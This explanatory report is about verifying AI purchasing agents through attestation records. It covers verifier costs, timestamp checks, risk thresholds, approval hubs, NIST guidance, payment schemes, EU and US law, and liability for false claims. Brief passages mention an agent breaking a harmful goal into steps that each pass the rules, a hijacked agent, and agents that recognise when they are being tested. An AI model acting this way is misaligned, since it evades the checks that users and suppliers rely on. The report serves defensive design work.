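To run its own verifier, the supplier would need certificates from every chip maker, reference values for every release of the agent's software and model, and up-to-date lists of unsafe firmware. Suppose this costs 30,000 euros a year, mostly in staff time, and an outside verifier charges 50 cents per check. The supplier's own verifier would be cheaper only above 60,000 checks a year. A large online marketplace might reach that number, but a bearings supplier probably wouldn't.

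If the supplier hires a verifier, it has to trust that verifier's judgement, because AR4SI doesn't require a verifier to prove how it arrived at a grade. The verifier also learns which companies are trading with each other. The supplier should at least keep its own list of acceptable verifiers, since the manufacturer has a reason to look for a lenient one. Before handing over private evidence, the manufacturer can ask for an attestation result about the verifier, as Birkholz and colleagues suggest.

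Voit and colleagues describe a case where a relying party can easily do the verifier's work itself. If the hardware proves which program is running, and nobody can change that program after it starts, the supplier only has to compare the program's identity with a short list. This doesn't work for the purchasing agent if the software firm can change the agent's prompt and tools while it runs.

They also propose a way to combine the two. An outside verifier grades the agent's machine at regular intervals. When an order arrives, the protected hardware signs the latest result together with the supplier's nonce. The supplier then does a few small checks of its own:

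- The answer contains the right nonce.
- The verifier's signature is valid.
- The hardware signed this result and not another.
- The hardware's key is the one named in the result.
- Not much time has passed since the verifier received its evidence.

If any check fails, the supplier treats the machine as ungraded. The supplier doesn't have to wait for the verifier, and the verifier doesn't have to judge the same evidence again for every supplier.

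### Dates that can't all be true

Even a record with a valid signature can contradict itself, because the issuer signs whatever the fields contain. In AgenTrust's TRACE example, the issue time is 1750676142, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, which converts to 23 June 2025 at 10:55:42 UTC. The log entry in the same record is dated 23 June 2026 at 09:15:42, almost a year later.

Two other fields conflict with the issue time. The model's version is 20251001, apparently a date in October 2025, and the format identifier contains the year 2026. The issue time is therefore probably the mistake. The supplier can reject the record and ask for a corrected one without working out which field is wrong.

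A simple rule would catch this automatically. Apart from small differences between clocks, the times in a record should satisfy

*t_observed ≤ t_issued ≤ t_logged ≤ t_now < t_expiry*

The log entry should also be made within a few minutes of the issue time. In the TRACE example, the log entry correctly comes after the issue time, but almost a year later. An age limit would also reject this example, but it would accept an old record with a new date. Only an earlier log entry could reveal that such a record is old.

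The supplier can check other fields in the same way. The record's digest of the weights must equal the one in the verifier's result. If the supplier can read the policy file, it can also check that the approval threshold there matches the one in the record.

### A rule for the remaining doubt

Even after all these checks, a record may still be false. Let *p* be the chance of this, *B* the supplier's gain from an honest deal and *L* its loss from a false one. If the supplier accepts, its expected result is

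*(1 − p) × B − p × L*

If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Accepting is therefore better when

*p < B / (B + L)*

Suppose the supplier would earn 4,000 euros on the bearings order if the record is true and lose 30,000 if it is false. The limit is then 4,000 / (4,000 + 30,000), or 11.8 per cent. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Highest acceptable chance of a false record |
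|---|---|---|---|
| The full order | €4,000 | €30,000 | 11.8% |
| An order a tenth the size | €400 | €3,000 | 11.8% |
| The small order, if it would also bring €1,000 in later business | €1,400 | €3,000 | 31.8% |
| The full order, with a tenth delivered and paid for before the rest | €4,000 | €3,000 | 57.1% |
| The full order, if a manager's approval lets the supplier recover half its loss | €4,000 | €15,000 | 21.1% |

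A smaller order doesn't change the limit if the gain and loss shrink together, but it helps when part of the gain stays the same, as with a promising new customer. Splitting the delivery helps even more, because the supplier risks little at first and still earns the full profit if the buyer is honest. However, a patient fraudster could pay for the first delivery and then disappear with the second.

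Human approval can also lower the chance that the record is false. Suppose the supplier puts that chance at 15 per cent, which is too high for the full order. It phones the manufacturer and asks a named manager to approve the purchase. If every honest order passes this test and one false order in ten does, the chance after a successful call is

*0.15 × 0.1 / (0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85) = 1.7 per cent*

The supplier can now accept the order.

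How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the size of the order. At a 2 per cent chance of a false record, the expected loss on the full order is 600 euros, so a 20-euro phone call is worth making. On a 200-euro order with the same proportions, the expected loss is 3 euros, and the call would cost more than it could save.

The supplier has to estimate *p*, and its estimate may be poor while purchasing agents are so new. It also shouldn't treat every outdated claim as a false deal. There may be a 12 per cent chance that the approval rule has changed since October, but the supplier loses money only if the manufacturer would also disown the order. On the other hand, fraudsters prefer large orders, so an estimate of *p* based on small ones will be too low. A supplier that couldn't survive a 30,000-euro loss should set a stricter limit than the formula gives.

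### Confirmations for a single action

An approval for a single order is a simple case of what Salfeld-Nebgen calls institutional attestation. In this design, the agent can plan freely but can't carry out high-risk actions on its own. It must collect signed confirmations from separate sources and take them to a hub, which either carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

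The supplier's ordering system could act as the hub. The agent declares its order for 400 bearings at 40,000 euros, and the system replies with a random identifier and a list of the facts it needs confirmed. The manufacturer's budget system might confirm that funds are available, its authorization server might confirm that the head of purchasing approved the order, and an outside verifier might confirm that the approved model is running. Each source signs a statement containing its name, the identifier, an expiry time and the facts it confirms.

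The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and checks that everything on its list is present. It then applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts and refuses the action unless the rule allows it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the rule requires all tests to pass, the tests to cover at least 80 per cent of the code, and two people to have approved the change. It also forbids unresolved review comments and serious known security flaws.

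If two sources use the same field name, the hub adds each source's name to its field. Otherwise, the budget system's `approved` might replace the authorization server's, and the supplier could mistake available money for a manager's consent.

Because every signature covers the identifier, the agent can't reuse last week's approval for today's order. The supplier must also fix the quantity, price and delivery address when it issues the identifier, or the agent could change them after collecting the confirmations. Once the order is complete, the hub issues a signed receipt. The rule for a later action can require this receipt. For example, the supplier could accept a return only with a receipt for the original order.

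The hub can confirm that a source signed a fact, but not that the fact is true. In the bearings case, two of the three sources belong to the manufacturer, so they protect the supplier much less against a dishonest manufacturer than against a faulty or hijacked agent. Collecting several confirmations also takes time and requires connections to other companies' systems, which may be reasonable for a 40,000-euro order but not for a box of screws.

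The design also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wants. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that an agent can break a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules. As with delegation, checking each order separately doesn't limit the total, so the supplier should also cap how much one agent can order in a day.

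## Who requires records and who answers for false ones

The supplier can require an agent to present a record before buying anything. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States imposes that requirement. The push to identify agents comes mostly from voluntary guidance, from governments planning for their own systems, and from payment and web companies that set conditions for using their networks.

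### Guidance from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, writes security guidance that is generally voluntary for private companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft from February, proposes a project on how companies can identify their agents and control what the agents may do. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples, not a rule. Several of the draft's questions to the public correspond to fields of an attestation record, including which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether to tie that identity to particular hardware, software or organisations, and how to revoke an agent's keys.

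The bearings order falls outside the project. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside a company, where the company has more control over the agent and the systems it uses, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Their list of candidate standards doesn't include the Entity Attestation Token or RFC 9334. The closest entry is SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Before issuing an identity, its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts such as which user account started the program, but not which model the program uses.

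Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on those responses, warns that people often share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish later who did what. The post calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also notes that an ordinary access token doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it. An attestation record avoids this weakness if the relying party requires the agent to sign with the subject's key.

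On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in the series on agents. Companies can use all of this material in contracts or internal rules, but none of it obliges the pump manufacturer to show the supplier anything.

US intelligence agencies have a similar problem with their own systems. In an August speech reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said that AI agents need broad access to work independently, which conflicts with the usual practice of granting as little access as possible. He said the only solution starts with "a common identity system". The government didn't have one across its agencies,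 and Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

PYMNTS compares the requirement to a digital birth certificate, although its article doesn't quote Cossa using the phrase. The comparison suits claims about lineage better than the rest of an attestation record. A birth certificate stays correct for life, but the software firm can make an attestation record outdated by changing the purchasing agent's tools.

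### Recognition by payment and web companies

Online shops need to distinguish a customer's shopping agent from a program that copies prices or tries out stolen cards. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, supports a scheme for this called Web Bot Auth:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs parts of each web request, including the shop's domain name and an expiry time.
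3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. Because the signature covers the shop's name, a fake bearings shop couldn't reuse it with the real supplier. But the basic scheme doesn't require the agent to sign the contents of its order, and a fraudster can publish keys on their own domain.

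Payment schemes add checks of the agent's permission to pay. The table describes them as their developers introduced them in 2025.

| Scheme | What the shop or bank can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published on a given domain sent this request to this shop | Whether the operator is honest |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa admitted the agent to its programme, and the agent signed this request to browse or pay | How the agent chose the product |
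| Mastercard Agent Pay | The payment token belongs to a registered agent that the cardholder allowed to pay | Whether the agent followed the cardholder's instructions |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The user signed this basket and price, or signed limits in advance | Whether the user understood what they signed |

None of the four gives the shop a measurement of the agent's model, system prompt or tools. A shop may not need one, since the card network has rules for settling disputed payments. Those rules don't cover a supplier that ships 40,000 euros' worth of bearings on invoice.

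Other groups working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents include GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys) and the biometrics company iProov, according to *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026). NIST says FIDO's work on tying agents' credentials to users is still at an early stage. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation announced that a framework donated to it would be renamed "Know Your Agent Operating System" (*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026). A relying party that sees such a label should ask exactly what was checked, because knowing an agent could mean knowing its owner, its permissions or its software.

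### What the laws require

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record. Most of its record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which include listed uses such as screening job applicants (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products such as lifts (Annex I). A purchasing agent for machine parts isn't among the listed uses. As Zhao and colleagues note, the logging and oversight duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. They start on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The 2026 amendment delayed the Annex III date by 16 months and the Annex I date by a year.

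Providers of high-risk systems have three main duties that produce records:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** The provider must describe the system's design, data, testing and oversight, and keep the documents for ten years.
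- **Conformity (Articles 43 and 47).** The provider must assess the system before selling it, and sign a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

The declaration of conformity is the nearest legal equivalent of an attestation record because it has to be machine-readable. It identifies the system and the provider, and is signed and dated. But it covers a product rather than a running copy, and the provider must produce it only for the authorities, not for a company that receives an order from the system. The provider doesn't have to include the digest of the weights or state who can stop a particular agent. For most Annex III uses, the declaration is also a self-assertion.

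The logs may not prove much either. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a given claim. Draft standards leave related gaps. The minimum log fields in AIMS, the IETF's draft for agents, include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the purchasing agent placed an order without showing that it was for 40,000 euros. NIST's draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

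The three US state laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to ordinary companies that use agents.

| Law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
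| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state requires of these developers. The frameworks and audits could support a claim about a model provider, but none of the three laws requires a machine-readable record of an individual agent.

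### Who answers for a false record

Suppose the supplier accepts the bearings order because of a false claim in the record and loses money. Who it can recover the loss from depends on who made the claim and whether that party owed the supplier a duty.

| False claim | Who made it | The supplier's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The duty manager can stop the agent | The manufacturer | Showing that this claim caused the loss |
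| The model descends from quill-2 | The model provider | It has no contract with the provider |
| A named person approves large orders | The auditor | Showing that the auditor owed it a duty of care |
| The machine loaded these weights | The verifier, from a hardware report | The verifier's contract may cap what it owes |

A contract gives the supplier the most direct claim. If the manufacturer warrants that every statement in its records is true, the supplier usually has to prove only that a statement was false and that it lost money as a result. To prove fraud, the supplier generally has to show that the manufacturer knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Either way, the supplier needs evidence that it relied on the statement, so it should keep the results of its checks. If the supplier's policy never required a contact who could stop the agent, a false contact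 address probably didn't affect its decision.

Compensation alone may not discourage lying. If a false claim earns the manufacturer *G* and the supplier discovers it with probability *q*, a penalty *F* removes the incentive only when

*q × F > G*

If the lie is worth 4,000 euros and the supplier catches one such lie in ten, the penalty has to exceed 40,000 euros to deter it. Besides requiring payment, a contract could let the supplier close the account or suspend credit.

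Public authorities can also impose penalties. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies that give authorities misleading information in response to a request. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

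The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that mislead customers about something important, even without proof of intent to deceive. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. Subpoenas are requests for evidence, not findings of wrongdoing. A supplier can't sue under the FTC's statute, so an investigation might lead to a penalty for a false record without recovering the supplier's loss.

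The FTC can also act against certifiers. In 2014, it accused TRUSTe, which issued the privacy seals that Edelman studied, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The false statement was about TRUSTe's own checks, and an auditor would be making the same kind of statement if it signed an agent's approval claim without examining any orders.

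### A false security score

A false claim that a company makes about itself can stand even after an independent assessment contradicts it, as happened with MORSECORP, a US defence contractor. Its contracts with the Army and Air Force required certain security controls, and contractors had to report how fully they had implemented them as a score from −203 to 110. In January 2021, MORSECORP reported 104.

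In July 2022, an outside consultant told MORSECORP that the correct score was −142. The company did not correct the score of 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement.

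The original report might have been an honest mistake, but the company could no longer believe it once the consultant had replied. A warranty for attestation records should therefore require the manufacturer to tell the truth when it signs and to withdraw any claim it later learns is false. The consultant's assessment didn't protect the government while only the contractor had it. If the bearings supplier relies on audits, it needs the auditor to report a bad result to a status service that suppliers can check.

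### Issuers and auditors

An issuer that vouches for other companies can limit its responsibility. For web certificates that include a company's name after extended checks, industry rules let the certificate authority cap its liability at as little as $2,000 for each relying party and certificate, far below the value of the bearings order. EU law is stricter with supervised providers of electronic seals. If a seal is wrong and someone suffers a loss, the provider must prove that it wasn't negligent, but it can limit its liability by announcing the limits in advance.

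Losing relying parties' trust can harm an issuer more than a lawsuit. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, because of repeated compliance failures. Suppliers could also remove a careless issuer from their trust anchors, but a single bearings supplier has much less influence than the maker of the most widely used browser.

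Auditors owe their main duties to the client. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used its accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Rules vary between countries, but a supplier that relies on an audit report cited in a record may have no claim against the auditor. The supplier can ask the auditor to confirm in writing that suppliers may rely on the report when deciding on orders. The auditor will probably charge more for that or cap its liability.

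### Should records be compulsory?

Supporters of stronger requirements argue that agents that can spend money or reach critical systems should be traceable to someone responsible. SpruceID told NIST in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that an agent's identity should include its owner, its hardware and software, its permissions, and a chain of delegation back to a legal person. Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarises, predict that trust in agents' purchases, especially expensive ones, will erode without strong accountability. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends short-lived identities tied to checkable facts such as signatures on code and models.

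The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) goes further and would require agents to hold a behavioural safety certificate before they may act in sensitive settings. Some supporters have a commercial interest, such as SpruceID, which sells credential software. The problem they describe is real, since passwords and keys are widely shared. But no jurisdiction yet requires attestation records from agents, so nobody can compare fraud before and after such a rule.

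A requirement might also miss the agents that matter most, because an operator with something to hide can have its agent log in with a person's password and pass as that person. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. If shops treat declared agents worse than people, honest operators will have a reason to stop declaring them. NIST makes the related point that the secure way to connect consumer agents also has to be the easy way.

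**Tracking.** Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A manufacturer's purchases reveal its business plans, but a private person's agent might book a clinic, contact a lawyer and buy political books in one afternoon. If the agent shows the same identifier each time, the clinic, lawyer and bookseller can combine what they know about that person.

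SpruceID's answer is to use a different identifier for each recipient, disclose only the necessary facts, and check revocation through status lists that don't report back to the issuer. South, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), also expects that agents can be authenticated and audited without people losing their privacy. These techniques protect the user from shops that combine their records, but not from the issuer, which has to know who the user is if every action must be traceable to a legal person. A law could let the issuer keep that name and reveal it only under a court order, so a shop would learn that someone is responsible but not who. The user would still depend on the issuer to resist improper requests and keep its files secure.

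**Gatekeeping.** If a few companies issue all the accepted records, they can decide which agents take part in commerce. In *Re*, a comment to NIST, astral100 notes that open networks have no central identity provider and argues that an agent should be able to keep its identity when it changes service. Kalyanasundaram (2026) proposes extending existing identity standards instead of building special ones for agents, which would make it easier for new issuers to enter.

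Web certificates support both sides of this argument. Let's Encrypt made them free and automatic, so even the smallest website can have one. But an authority's certificates are of little use unless a handful of browser makers accept them, as Entrust found. Open formats prevent a monopoly on issuing records, but they don't stop a few companies from deciding which issuers count.

**Open-weight models.** How a law would affect people who build or run open-weight models depends on which claims it required. Anyone can compute a public model's digest, and outsiders can test its weights for shared ancestry, so its lineage is easier to check than a closed model's. But a volunteer project that publishes a model may have nobody to sign endorsements for every modified version, and a small firm that runs one on its own server may lack hardware evidence that others accept. A list of approved models could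 exclude both, even if their agents behave well. The House chairs' proposal to keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work shows that some policymakers already want to use origin as a test.

**Badges mistaken for safety.** An "attested agent" badge could mislead people as the lock icon in web browsers did. The lock meant only that the connection was encrypted, but just 11 per cent of participants in a 2021 Google study understood this. By the time Chrome replaced the icon in 2023, nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections too. Similarly, an agent with genuine weights and a named owner can still place a foolish order. Having software check specific claims is less likely to lead to this mistake than showing people a badge, provided that whoever writes the software's policy knows what each claim covers.

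These objections are stronger against some requirements than others. A law could require agents that place business orders above 10,000 euros to present a signed statement of which company will pay, how much the agent may spend and whom to call to stop it. Any registered company could make that statement, whichever model it used, and no private person would have to reveal anything. The requirement would also be relatively easy to enforce, because a supplier could refuse to ship without the statement. A compulsory safety certificate would need tests that predict how an agent behaves in real work, but the available tests still have trouble with agents that change their tools or recognise when they are being tested.
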